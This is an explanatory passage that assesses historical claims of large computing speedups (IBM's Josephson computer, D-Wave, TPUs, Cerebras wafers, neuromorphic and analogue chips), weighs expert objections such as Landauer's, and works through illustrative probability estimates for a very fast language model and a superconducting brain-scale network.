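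In *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, Andrew Kahng, who helped lead the roadmap's design group, describes how the group lowered its forecasts of clock rates. In 2001 it assumed that they would grow by 17% a year. In 2007 it accepted a limit of 130 watts per chip and cut the growth to 8%, and by 2013 it expected 4%. Over the roadmap's 15-year horizon, those rates multiply speed by about 10.5, 3.2 and 1.8. Clock rates were already levelling off when the group chose 8%, but it feared that forecasting no growth would stall innovation that other products needed. Because the roadmap was partly a target, it was unreliable as a neutral prediction.

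In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a book that forecasts superhuman machine intelligence, Ray Kurzweil treated the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors as a forecast, though it wasn't meant as one. The book's chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* takes its values for 2001 to 2016 from the roadmap's 2002 update. The mistake did less damage to Kurzweil's wider argument than it might seem, because computers kept gaining throughput after their clock speeds stopped rising.

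### IBM's superconducting computer

Great Sky's circuits contain Josephson junctions, and IBM spent nearly 20 years trying to build a computer from these junctions. *Between research and development* (Mody, 2016) traces the project to the physicist Juri Matisoo, who showed in 1966 that a junction could switch in less than a nanosecond. This was a good demonstration of a component. At its peak in the early 1980s, the project employed about 125 people and cost $20 million a year. The US National Security Agency paid about a quarter of that, because it wanted a faster machine for breaking Soviet codes.

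By 1982 the quoted switching time was down to 7 trillionths of a second. *National Geographic* reported that a refrigerated computer the size of a grapefruit might carry out 60 million instructions per second, ten times as many as the high-performance machines of the day. Even by this optimistic estimate, each instruction would take about as long as 2,400 switches in sequence.

IBM's private estimates were lower. In 1980 a committee under Emerson Pugh, a physicist and manager, compared Josephson chips with the silicon chips expected over the next 15 years. It concluded that a Josephson chip could someday be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip that gave off the same heat. One senior colleague thought the advantage would be at most threefold, too little to justify the programme. Later that year, 12 of the 15 members of a task force voted to cancel the programme, but a new director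 won two more years for it.

Pugh's next study was worse for the project. Junctions occasionally failed to reset at the end of a clock cycle, and the remedies would have lowered their top speed. The memory cells were also hard to shrink, and silicon had improved more than anyone expected when the project began. IBM cancelled the project on 23 September 1983. According to Physics Today, the company's two main reasons were the rapid progress of semiconductors and the difficulty of designing a cache, the fast memory close to a processor. Mody found that veterans of the project now accept the decision but still disagree about which problem justified it.

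Japanese researchers continued and got much further. Tech Monitor reported that Fujitsu had made a 4-bit Josephson processor 25 times as fast as its silicon counterparts, and that NEC had made a small memory chip five times as fast as the best silicon ones. A program that often had to wait for memory would have sped up by much less than 25 times. According to another Tech Monitor report, a Japanese government laboratory built a complete computer from four chips and claimed a billion instructions per second, but the machine had only 26,000 junctions. The government's programme ended in 1989 because, much as with IBM's, nobody could make such machines large before silicon caught up.

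This history counts against Great Sky, but not decisively. Its design stores each connection's strength beside the circuit that uses it, so it doesn't need the cache that IBM struggled to design. Neural networks should also tolerate an occasional faulty signal better than a code-breaking program would. But large memory cells and the continuing improvement of silicon chips are still problems for Great Sky.

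### D-Wave's hundred million

D-Wave, a Canadian company, sells machines that search for the best combination of settings for many on/off variables. The possible combinations can be pictured as a landscape in which better ones lie lower. A common software method, simulated annealing, moves around this landscape at random and has to climb over any ridge between it and a deeper valley. D-Wave's machine, a quantum annealer, can sometimes pass through a ridge, which physicists call tunnelling.

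In 2015 a Google team reported that, on problems with 945 variables, the D-Wave 2X found the best setting about 100 million times faster than simulated annealing on a single processor core (Denchev, Boixo and colleagues, *What is the Computational Value of Finite Range Tunneling?*).

The problem was "specifically engineered" to make simulated annealing fail. Its variables came in clusters of eight, and reaching the best setting meant flipping whole clusters. A program that flips one variable at a time has to cross a tall, thin energy barrier, which is where tunnelling helps most. Running simulated annealing on a single core also widened the gap. It needed about a billion independent runs for a typical problem, and different cores could do these at the same time. A million cores would cut the measured speedup from a factor of 180 million to 180.

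Better software eliminated the rest. An algorithm by Alex Selby treats each cluster as one variable with 256 possible values, so the ridge disappears. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told MIT News that this algorithm, on an ordinary computer, "totally outperforms the D-Wave machine" on all the problems Google tested. Selby's method exploits the structure of these particular problems, but Mandrà, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Strengths and weaknesses of weak-strong cluster problems*, found that general-purpose methods also beat the D-Wave machine. They described simulated annealing as one of the least efficient methods in common use.

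Denchev and colleagues had said all along that their results did not justify claiming a quantum speedup. In Google's announcement, *When can Quantum Annealing win?*, Neven (2015) also named simulated annealing as the comparison. The exaggeration came mostly from popular accounts, which reported the result as a 100-million-fold speedup over ordinary chips.

Aaronson, in *Google, D-Wave, and the case of the factor-10^8 speedup for WHAT?*, adds that the ordinary chip had in effect been simulating the D-Wave machine. By that standard, a teacup also breaks much faster than a computer can simulate every crack. A customer would first have to translate a practical problem into a form that fits the machine's wiring, and that might erase any advantage.

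*Insert D-Wave Post Here*, also by Aaronson, describes a similar earlier case. In 2013, researchers reported a 3,600-fold speedup for D-Wave's machine. They had compared it only with programs that guarantee the best answer, and the advantage disappeared when others tried programs that usually find the best answer but don't guarantee it.

### Two designs that succeeded

Google started its first Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, because it forecast in 2013 that it would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Its engineers set out to build a chip with ten times the performance of a GPU for the same money, and had it running in data centres 15 months later.

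*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compared Google's TPU with an Intel server processor and an Nvidia GPU of the same period, using six neural networks that represented 95% of Google's demand. The TPU had 29.2 times the Intel chip's throughput and 15.3 times the GPU's. The figure of 29.2 is an average that gives more weight to the networks Google used most. Individual networks ran between 1.2 and 71 times as fast on the TPU as on the Intel chip, so a company with a different mix of work could have seen a much smaller gain.

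The claim about TPUs had better support when it was published than any other in this group. TPUs had already been doing the work in question for about two years, and they have since become one of the main kinds of AI hardware. Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures* that Google trains its Gemini models on them and that Anthropic has arranged to use up to a million.

Wafer-scale chips took much longer to succeed. Gene Amdahl, of Amdahl's law, tried to make them in the 1980s at a company called Trilogy Systems and failed. IEEE Spectrum's *Cerebras’s Giant Chip Will Smash Deep Learning’s Speed Barrier* explains that Trilogy had no way to cope with manufacturing defects, which are almost certain to occur somewhere on a chip that large. If defects fall at random, the chance that a chip has none is:

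P(no defects) = e<sup>−dA</sup>

Here d is the average number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area. If d is 0.1, a chip of 8 square centimetres has a 45% chance of having no defects, while a Cerebras wafer, at 462 square centimetres, has a chance of about 10<sup>−20</sup>.

Cerebras can use a wafer that has defects. Its first one had 400,000 small, identical processors, with enough spares to replace the faulty ones. At the defect rate above, about 46 processors would fail, or roughly 0.01%. The engineers also had to deliver 20,000 amperes through a million copper posts. They spent a year and a half inventing a material to keep the posts connected as the parts warmed and expanded by different amounts.

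When IEEE Spectrum visited, the company was promising to train neural networks in hours instead of weeks and boasting of 10,000 times the usual memory bandwidth. It had not published results on the standard benchmark, so outsiders had little reason to believe the larger claims. Its hardware now runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 14 times the standard speed, which is a real success, but in running models instead of training them. Trilogy's failure was a poor guide to wafer-scale chips in general because a different design could avoid its main problem.

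### A thousand times faster at one thing

In July 2019, Intel unveiled a system of 64 neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's spiking neurons. MIT Technology Review's *Intel’s new AI chips can crunch data 1,000 times faster* (2019) specified that 1,000 times was the maximum gain over more general-purpose processors, on certain tasks. Seven years later, neuromorphic chips are still not among the designs that Peake says have won real deployment, which are GPUs, chips similar to the TPU, Cerebras's wafers and Groq's chips.

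A more recent claim concerns an analogue chip, which calculates with varying electrical quantities instead of 1s and 0s. Peking University's *China’s analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (2025) says that the chip could reach this speed "with future improvements". The headline of Live Science's *China solves 'century-old problem' with new analog chip* presents the factor of 1,000 as already achieved, though the article is more careful. Even with those improvements, Amdahl's law means that the benefit would depend on how much of a task consists of the matrix calculations that the chip speeds up.

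In 2026 a team led by the same university announced a chip made with memristors, components that store values as electrical resistance. The chip was used to reconstruct the folded surface of the brain in three dimensions. *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026) uses a mixture of measurements and simulations to estimate that it is 50 to 478 times as fast as an A100, a general-purpose chip from 2020. The new chip was 4 to 36 times as fast as the best specialised hardware for this kind of calculation.

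Peking University titled its 2026 announcement *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain*. *New Chip Matches Real-Time Human Brain Speed*, from Neuroscience News, explains that "speed" here refers to the millisecond timescale on which brain activity unfolds. The chip takes about 2 milliseconds for one step of its calculation. That may be very useful to surgeons, but it is unrelated to how fast a machine can think.

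| Claim | Support when made | Outcome so far | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rates of 28.8 billion per second by 2016 (2001) | Extrapolation from existing chips | About a fivefold shortfall | Heat |
| Josephson chips 3 to 6 times as fast as silicon (1980) | Component demonstration | IBM gave up in 1983 | Silicon improved, and memory was difficult |
| D-Wave 100 million times faster (2015) | System demonstration on one artificial problem | No advantage over better software | Weak baseline |
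| TPU 29 times a CPU's throughput (2017) | Measured gain on useful work | Wide use | Google designed it for work it already had |
| Wafer-scale training in hours, not weeks (2020) | Working system, no public benchmark | Wide use, mainly for running models | The design tolerates defects |
| Neuromorphic system up to 1,000 times faster (2019) | System demonstration on selected tasks | No wide deployment | Probably the narrow range of tasks |
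| Analogue chip 1,000 times faster (2025) | Component demonstration plus a projection | Too early to say | – |
| Memristor chip up to 478 times faster (2026) | Measurements and simulations on one task | Too early to say | – |

### How a factor shrinks

Even an accurately measured speedup can fall sharply when the test conditions change. In one test, the TPU ran its most heavily used type of network 41 times as fast as the Intel chip. Google required almost every answer within 7 milliseconds, and the Intel chip could meet that deadline only at 42% of its full throughput. Without the deadline, the TPU would have been 21 times as fast.

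The TPU also benefited from using 8-bit whole numbers, while the Intel chip used more precise numbers that take longer to process. When Jouppi and colleagues rewrote one network to use 8-bit numbers on the Intel chip, it ran about 3.5 times as fast. If the network in this comparison had gained as much, the factor would have dropped from 21 to 6. Google was right to include the deadline because it was a real requirement, but the TPU's advantage would have been much smaller for a customer without one.

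Speed estimates can easily leave out overheads. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that faster memory would make the TPU 3.9 times as fast, or 3.2 times once they included the time it spent communicating with its host computer. The D-Wave comparison included only the 20 microseconds that each search took, not the time needed to load the problem or read out the answer.

Small prototypes also avoid some problems of full-size machines. Fujitsu's 4-bit processor didn't need the long wires or large memory of a full computer, and Great Sky's small chips don't need to send signals between wafers.

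A rival technology can also catch up while engineers are still building. According to Peake, the speed of ordinary processors on a single chain of instructions grew by 52% a year in the 1980s. The time such a rival needs to erase a lead of S is:

t = ln S / ln 1.52

If rival hardware improves by 52% a year, a threefold speed lead lasts 2.6 years and a sixfold lead 4.3, so IBM's Josephson computer would have had to reach customers very quickly. By 2018 growth had slowed to 3% a year, at which a threefold lead would last 37 years, but AI hardware is improving much faster than that. A true million-fold lead would last 33 years even against a rival improving by 52% a year, but only 11 if weak baselines and overheads had already reduced it to a hundredfold.

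This last kind of shrinkage doesn't apply to comparisons with people. Better silicon can remove the commercial reason for building an exotic machine, but it can't reduce the machine's speed-up over human brains, which don't get faster from year to year. IBM's project failed partly because ordinary computers became so fast, and ordinary processors later passed the 60 million instructions per second that *National Geographic* had imagined. Anyone who predicted much faster computers in 1982 was right, even if they expected the wrong technology. If they improve by 52% a year, conventional processors become 1,000 times as fast in under 17 years without any single major invention.

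### A small and famous sample

Eight cases are too few for a reliable success rate, and two have no outcome yet. They also aren't a random selection. The TPU and Cerebras are in the group because they succeeded, and IBM's project and D-Wave's result are in it because their disappointments became well known. Eight cases picked without knowing the results might have shown a different balance of successes and disappointments.

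The speedups that have held up on varied, useful work are all below 100 times, and no claim of 1,000 times or more has held up on such work yet. This is a reason to doubt a new claim of that size, though perhaps not as strong as it seems. Journalists are more likely to report an extreme speedup than a modest one, even when the evidence is poor, so the large claims in the sample may be unusually weak.

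Counting obscure successes could make the record look better. Jouppi and colleagues mention T0, a custom chip that few people outside the field have heard of. Researchers installed it in 25 workstations for speech recognition, starting in 1995. It ran neural networks 25 times as fast as a standard workstation, nearly the same speedup as the TPU's 20 years later.

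## How much weight expert objections deserve

Earlier promises are only a rough guide to a new machine, but experts can examine the machine itself. Rolf Landauer, the IBM physicist who discovered the minimum energy for erasing a bit, spent about 30 years doing that. Lloyd (1999) recalls in an obituary, *Head and heart of the physics of information*, that Landauer wanted every paper on quantum computing to carry a footnote warning that the proposal "relies on speculative technology", does not allow for every source of noise, unreliability and manufacturing error, and "probably will not work".

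Seth Lloyd, who had proposed a quantum computer of his own, agreed with the footnote, because most ideas in any field of technology fail. But the warning applies to each proposal separately. If 20 groups each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of them succeeded would be:

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%

Real groups share many of the same problems, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, good reasons to doubt each scheme may not justify dismissing the whole field.

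### What a good switch has to do

Landauer's general argument was about what computers need from their parts. In *Can We Switch by Control of Quantum Mechanical Transmission?*, a column in Physics Today, Landauer (1989) compared a good switch to a door or a tap. Anyone who pushes hard enough can open a door, and the force doesn't have to be exact. Physicists were then proposing switches that used quantum interference to control electrons in tiny structures. These switches worked only for particular inputs and dimensions, and each sample behaved differently depending on where its defects happened to be. An ordinary transistor averages out such irregularities.

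Ordinary circuits push every signal back towards a clean 0 or 1 at each step. In *Fashions in Science and Technology* (1997), Landauer complained that many proposed replacements for the transistor could not do this. If a signal loses 1% of its strength at each step and nothing restores it, 37% is left after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000.

The parts must also become more reliable as their number grows, for the same reason that larger chips are more likely to have defects. If one part in 10 million is faulty, a machine that needs all of its million parts has a 90% chance of working. With a billion parts, the chance is practically zero. Testing one device in a laboratory would reveal none of these problems.

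Landauer (1990), in *Advanced technology and truth in advertising*, thought it reasonable that most new proposals fail. He complained that scientists promoted them without hesitation and gave critics little opportunity to respond.

Anyone who predicted that every new technology would fail would usually be right, even without knowing anything about the technologies. Landauer's exceptions are therefore better evidence of good judgement than the failures he predicted correctly. In 1990 he put neural networks in a separate category because decades of work on them seemed to be producing something. The 1989 column listed battery-powered cars and Josephson junctions among the ideas that had deserved serious study, and added that the engineers who gave them up knew the decision might not be final. Neural networks and battery-powered cars have since succeeded, and Great Sky is trying Josephson junctions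 again.

### Switching light with light

Landauer's best-supported objection was to optical logic, in which one beam of light switches another. Two beams normally pass straight through each other. To make them interact, engineers have to send them through a material whose properties change in strong light, which takes a lot of energy and produces a lot of heat. Electrons, by contrast, affect one another easily because they carry an electric charge.

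In *The Future Evolution of the Computer*, Landauer (1970) relied on an analysis by R. W. Keyes and J. A. Armstrong, who had examined the existing proposals for optical logic and found that all of them needed high energies. Landauer added that this did not rule out every future design.

According to Landauer, researchers in the 1960s realised that light from one laser could shut off another very quickly, but soon found that the scheme was poor in every other way. Optical logic nevertheless attracted attention again in the 1980s, and the New York Times covered it at least four times. One headline was "Speed of Light for Computing", although the signals in ordinary computers also travel as electromagnetic waves.

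Bell Labs made the most progress. *Optical logic and the self electro-optic effect device (SEED)* described a gate called SEED in 1984 that gave off much less heat than earlier ones. Miller (2010), in *Are optical transistors the logical next step?*, wrote that apparently only one optical device, a later version of SEED, had ever met the practical requirements well enough to be built into large logic systems. That version combined light detectors with modulators, so electrons still did the switching. By 2010, a silicon logic operation used about a femtojoule, and engineers expected future operations to use at most the energy of a few hundred photons.

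David Miller's verdict deserves extra weight because it went against his own interests. Stanford University's *Optical logic?* explains that one of his early discoveries helped start serious work on the subject.

Light turned out to be useful in computers for communication rather than logic. A wire has to be charged along its whole length, while a light beam needs only enough energy to charge the detector at the far end. Optical links connected computer cabinets by 2010 and now carry data between chips. Crease reports in *Can Optical Computing Bounce Back?* that industrial research strategists used to consider optical computers about as sensible as "fusion-powered desk lamps". They were right about logic, but anyone who applied that attitude to all uses of light in computers would have missed a valuable technology. Using the failure of optical logic against Great Sky would be a similar mistake,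 because its chips compute with electrons and use light only to send messages.

Keyes was less accurate about silicon, whose future speed he underestimated. Landauer's 1970 article cites his calculation that ordinary transistors could become about ten times faster than the best laboratory circuits before they got too small to shed their heat. By Landauer's figures, that limit is a delay of roughly 17 trillionths of a second per logic step. A laboratory had reached 13 trillionths by 1989, and Miller put the internal speed of transistors in 2010 at around one trillionth. Because silicon improved more than Keyes expected, the outlook for optical logic was even worse than he and Armstrong thought.

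### The noise objection to quantum computers

Landauer's objection to quantum computing fared worse. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of the two:

Ψ = α|0⟩ + β|1⟩

The numbers α and β can vary continuously, and every combination is a legitimate state. Landauer argued that a machine therefore cannot distinguish a state slightly disturbed by noise from one the calculation was supposed to produce. Quantum mechanics also forbids copying an unknown qubit, so the machine can't keep spares for comparison. Errors would build up until the answer was worthless.

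DiVincenzo and Loss (1997), in *Quantum Information is Physical*, describe how Peter Shor and Andrew Steane found a way around this. They stored the information in the relationships between several qubits instead of in any single one. A simplified version uses three:

α|000⟩ + β|111⟩

To find out whether noise has flipped one of the three qubits, the machine checks whether the first matches the second and whether the second matches the third. The two results identify the flipped qubit without revealing α or β, so the machine can flip it back and continue the calculation. Qubits also suffer another type of error, and a code that can correct any error in a single qubit needs at least five qubits. Because the checks have yes-or-no answers, they give a quantum computer the restoration that Landauer said it lacked.

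DiVincenzo and Loss concluded that Landauer was "wrong on this point", but credited his objection with making Shor and Steane think about the problem. They also accepted that the theory left the practical difficulties unsolved. The extra qubits and checks are noisy too, so error correction helps only if the parts are already reliable enough. The 1997 estimate was that a qubit had to keep its state about a million times longer than one operation took.

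Convincing experiments took much longer. In December 2024, Google reported that its Willow chip had stored one protected qubit in grids of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 physical qubits, plus others for the checks. Each larger grid cut the error rate by a factor of about 2.14. The largest had an error rate of 0.143% per round of checks, and its information lasted more than twice as long as in the best single qubit on the chip. If the trend continued, the number of further enlargements needed for an error rate of one in a million would be:

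ln(0.00143 / 0.000001) / ln 2.14 ≈ 9.5

Ten enlargements would give a grid of 27 by 27, or nearly 1,500 physical qubits including those that check for errors. A useful computer would need many such grids working together, which is expensive and difficult. But the experiment showed that error correction can reduce noise in a real device, as the theory had predicted.

The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov renewed the objection in *The Case Against Quantum Computing*, a 2018 essay for IEEE Spectrum. He argued that describing 1,000 qubits takes about 2<sup>1000</sup>, or 10<sup>300</sup>, continuous numbers, and that nobody could ever control so many. In an online forum thread of the same name, the user nsaspook quotes the essay's advice that researchers should still heed Landauer's disclaimer.

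The reply is that nobody has to control each of these values. A thousand tossed coins also have 2<sup>1000</sup> possible outcomes, each with its own probability, but a person can toss them one at a time. Engineers likewise operate on one or two qubits at a time, and DiVincenzo and Loss had already explained that error correction works without knowing a qubit's amplitudes, α and β. It would be more reasonable to doubt that anyone can make enough good qubits at an acceptable cost, but that is a much weaker claim than Dyakonov's.

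Landauer softened his position as the evidence changed. According to Lloyd, he still believed at the end of his life that nobody would build a large quantum computer, but admitted that it had become considerably more plausible.

### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of AI hardware

A recent dispute about AI hardware is harder to settle. In December 2025, Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for methods of storing a model's weights in fewer bits, published *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do anything a person can. Dettmers argued that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from one-time improvements, such as lower precision. He predicted that improvements to whole racks of chips would run out in 2026 or 2027. He also argued that making models larger would be physically feasible for only one or two more years,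 because steady progress needs exponentially growing resources.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied within days. According to the summary of his reply in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. The models of 2025 had also been trained on older hardware, so the effect of the newest chips was still to come.

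The main question is how much of that idle capacity engineers can use. At 20% utilisation, perfect software could make training at most five times faster. Dettmers would answer that the arithmetic circuits are idle because data can't reach them fast enough. That is largely true when a model is answering a single user, because reading the weights takes far longer than the arithmetic. Better software can't recover most of the idle capacity on the same chip, though serving many users at once can.

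Results from 2026 count against Dettmers's broader forecast. He suggested that AI progress might be reaching a plateau, but METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before. The limits on data movement also proved less rigid than he implied. Nvidia's Rubin reads its memory more than six times as fast as an H100, and Cerebras's wafers run a leading model at up to 14 times its standard speed. These speeds don't refute the claim about GPU performance per dollar, since a faster chip can also cost more.

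Dettmers's deadline for larger models has not passed. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, reported in October 2026 that companies had 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and would add 50 gigawatts in 2027. It is less certain about 2028, partly because of a freeze on permits in Texas. Investors evidently expect larger models to be profitable, but they could be wrong.

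The essay's title goes further than its evidence. The hardware argument is mostly that progress will become very expensive, but it may still happen if enough people are willing to pay for it.

### Four kinds of objection

Experts can object that a machine is impossible, that a particular design will fail, that it will arrive late, or that it won't pay. These objections call for different knowledge and have different consequences:

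| Objection | Whose judgement matters most | Example | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is impossible | Physicists who can name the law it breaks | A brain-sized network sped up a billion-fold, with distant parts exchanging signals at every step | Nothing, if the law covers every design |
| This design will fail | Engineers who have built similar parts | Optical logic that uses too much energy | Another design succeeds |
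| It will be late | People who have taken hardware from laboratory to factory | Wafer-scale chips, decades after Trilogy | The same machine arrives later |
| It won't pay | Customers, investors and makers of rival products | IBM's Josephson computer | A customer with unusual needs buys it, or costs fall |

An expert on one of these questions may know little about another. A physicist who understands Josephson junctions may not know what a data centre would pay for them. Dettmers's knowledge of GPUs makes the essay's warning about memory valuable, but it helps much less in predicting whether society will keep paying for larger models.

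Claims of impossibility need the most careful checking, because experts can easily mistake the limits of known designs for limits on all designs. Landauer did this more than once. In *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding* (1994), he admits that he did not believe Charles Bennett's explanation of reversible computing in 1971 and took months to accept it. He had assumed that the designer of such a machine would have to anticipate every possible path through the calculation. The noise objection to quantum computing had a similar weakness, because it was correct for every design proposed at the time but not for all possible designs.

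Specific criticism is more useful than general doubt because other people can check it. The critic who called the 10,000-fold figure "utterly false" withdrew the objection after learning that it counted transistors instead of steps. Primavera and Shainline could answer the complaint about fan-in with a circuit design. But nsaspook's suggestion that nature may have a "no free lunch" rule for quantum interactions doesn't identify a problem engineers could fix or a claim readers could test. General doubt from someone with a good record still matters, but mainly as a reminder of how often new technologies fail.

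An objection should lose most of its weight once someone answers it, even if a famous expert raised it. If nobody has answered it, it should keep its weight until someone measures what it disputes. For Great Sky, that would include the efficiency of light sources on its own chips.

### Why experts keep quiet

In 1950 Landauer joined a government laboratory where a sizeable group was trying to build a nuclear-powered aeroplane. He and some colleagues had the "quiet suspicion" that wound-up rubber bands might be more practical. Their job was to help make the aeroplane work, and an outsider who heard no objections from them could easily have concluded that the experts approved.

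Landauer thought the whole system favoured enthusiasts. People who need funding write optimistic papers and organise conferences, and they rarely invite their critics. Officials who have approved a grant want to show that they chose well, so they renew it. Sceptics gain little by speaking up. When a field dies, nobody has much reason to publish what went wrong, so later researchers may repeat the mistake. Even published criticism can go unanswered. Landauer had found counterexamples to the common belief that sending a bit always uses a minimum amount of energy, but only one researcher took up the debate.

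Sceptics have interests too. Landauer's employer sold computers made of transistors, although it also spent nearly 20 years on a possible replacement. Dettmers's group began building its coding models with just 32 GPUs, an approach that would look better if larger models stopped improving. Fu's company sells computing services, so it benefits if customers believe that today's chips can still deliver much more performance. These interests don't make the sceptics' arguments wrong, but they are a good reason to prefer arguments that outsiders can check.

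A lack of published expert criticism is only weak evidence that a proposal is sound. Suppose, for illustration, that experts publish detailed criticism of 10% of unsound proposals and 2% of sound ones. Published criticism then multiplies the odds that a proposal is unsound by 5, while a lack of it multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.98, or about 0.92. A lack of criticism would be stronger evidence if many qualified people had studied the proposal and had a reason to report its faults.

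Companies can give experts a reason to examine a new design by asking them to. When IBM had Pugh's committee compare Josephson chips with future silicon, it got a specific estimate of the likely advantage. That estimate was far more useful than the enthusiasm in magazines or the silence of engineers who had never examined the design.

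## How to put a probability on such a forecast

To estimate how likely a machine is to arrive, a forecaster can split the judgement into smaller guesses that other people can inspect and change. No formula supplies the probability, and expert objections show only what could go wrong with the machine.

Two claims with very different support serve as examples. One is that by the end of 2030 a language model of leading quality will write 100,000 tokens per second for one user. The other is that by 2040 a brain-sized superconducting optoelectronic network will run a million times faster than the brain. The probabilities are illustrative, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the calculation.

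### Making the claim checkable

No test could settle either claim as it stands. Each needs a factor, a baseline, a task, a standard of quality, a cost and a date:

| Detail | Fast language model | Superconducting network |
|---|---|---|
| Factor | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Baseline | A person thinking at 10 tokens per second | A skilled person's working time |
| Task | Writing new text and code in a single answer | A day's reasoning: 8 hours for the person, 29 milliseconds for the machine |
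| Quality | Matches the best public model of a year earlier | Judges who don't know the source accept its work as often as the person's |
| Cost | Customers can buy access | Under $10 billion to build |
| Date | 31 December 2030 | 31 December 2040 |

These choices change the probability a great deal. The forecast would be much easier to meet if a model only had to match GPT-5.6 Sol, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from smaller models. If the forecast only required a superconducting network whose neurons fire a million times as often as real ones, it could come true without the network being able to think.

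### Starting from past cases

The next step is to grade the evidence for each claim. For the language model, a demonstrated system reaches 750 tokens per second, and the remaining 133-fold gain is a projection. Great Sky has working components and small working networks, but only a feasibility argument supports the factor of a million.

For the language model, the most useful reference class is the recent growth in speed. Reaching 100,000 tokens per second by the end of 2030 would take roughly a threefold gain every year. With five more years, a 1.7-fold annual gain would be enough. Speed grew about 2.8-fold a year between early 2024, when Erdil calculated 50 tokens per second, and August 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol reached 750. At that rate, speed would reach about 73,000 by the end of 2030. But much of the gain came from moving large models from GPUs to wafer-sized chips, which can only happen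 once. Cerebras's own hardware became about 1.5 times as fast on one model in roughly a year, and at that rate GPT-5.6 Sol's speed would reach only about 4,000.

Suppose the faster trend has a 25% chance of continuing, and would then give a 40% chance of success, while the slower trend gives 1%:

0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.01 ≈ 11%

For the superconducting network, past hardware claims are less helpful. Three earlier claims of 1,000 times or more are old enough to judge, two about D-Wave and one about Intel's neuromorphic system, and none held up on varied, useful work. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a probability from few cases, gives (s + 1) / (n + 2) for s successes in n attempts. With no successes in three, that is 20%, which seems far too high for this machine. The rule would give 1% only after 98 straight failures, so a very low estimate has to come from the details of the machine.

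### Breaking the claim into steps

One route to the fast language model is to run 10,000 forward passes per second and get ten tokens from each. A model with 100 layers would then have 1 microsecond per layer. Taalas's HC1 takes about 2 microseconds per layer, even with a small model. Getting ten tokens per pass would require a helper model to guess 13 tokens ahead with 95% accuracy on each, which is plausible for predictable code but hard for original prose.

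If q is the probability that every step on the main route succeeds, and r is the probability that another route works if the main one fails, the total is:

P = q + (1 − q) × r

The last column in each table shows how the total changes when one input moves across its plausible range and the others stay the same.

| Fast language model | Probability, if the earlier steps succeed | Plausible range | Effect on total |
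|---|---|---|---|
| A leading model completes 10,000 passes per second | 30% | 10–60% | 7–19% |
| Each pass yields ten tokens without loss of quality | 40% | 20–70% | 8–17% |
| A company sells it and an outsider measures it in time | 60% | 40–80% | 10–14% |
| Another route works, if this one fails | 5% | 1–15% | 8–21% |
| **Total** | **12%** | | |

| Superconducting network | Probability, if the earlier steps succeed | Plausible range | Effect on total |
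|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers put efficient light sources on the wafers | 35% | 15–60% | 0.8–1.7% |
| Someone pays for a brain-sized machine and it works | 20% | 5–40% | 0.7–1.9% |
| It runs a million times faster, even over long distances | 25% | 10–50% | 0.8–1.9% |
| It learns to reason as well as a skilled person | 40% | 20–70% | 0.8–1.7% |
| Another superconducting design works, if this one fails | 0.5% | 0.1–2% | 0.8–2.7% |
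| **Total** | **1.2%** | | |

The language model's chance is 2% if every input takes its lowest plausible value and 44% if every input takes its highest. For the superconducting network, the range is 0.1% to 10%. The ranges overlap between 2% and 10%, but the language model is probably the more likely of the two, because its main estimate of 12% is above the network's highest figure and its lowest figure is above the network's main estimate of 1.2%.

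Rewording the claims affects the forecast about as much as changing the inputs. If the superconducting machine only had to exist and fire fast enough, the last two steps would no longer apply, and the main route alone would have a 7% chance. If the language model only had to match GPT-5.6 Sol, a forecaster might double the first probability to 60% and triple the chance of another route to 15%, which would raise the total from 12% to 27%.

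A single bad input can spoil the whole calculation. An earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, which pointed to the 2050s for human-level AI, went wrong largely because its figure for progress in algorithms was too low. In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one commenter suspected that if that input had been right, social pressure would have led Cotra to adjust another one until the answer looked respectable. The blog's author disagreed, because Cotra had used the only study available at the time. Nobody can settle that now, but forecasters can guard against adjusting inputs to suit the answer by writing them all down before multiplying.

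### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some people distrust this whole method. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky criticises a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver from August 2015. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, for a total of about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

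Yudkowsky identifies three errors in forecasts of this kind. Forecasters often estimate the probability of each stage from the world as it looks today, when they should assume all the earlier stages have succeeded. They forget there may be other ways to reach the outcome. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages. If ten steps each have a true probability of 90%, the chance that all succeed is 35%. A forecaster who cautiously puts each at 80% gets 11%, and one who says 70% gets 3%.

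The first error is easy to make with the superconducting network. The table puts the chance that someone will train such a network to reason well at 40%, because it assumes that someone has already spent billions of dollars on a brain-sized one, which probably means that smaller networks have been very successful. Without that assumption, a forecaster today might say only 5%, and using that figure in the table would cut the main route's probability from 0.7% to less than 0.1%.

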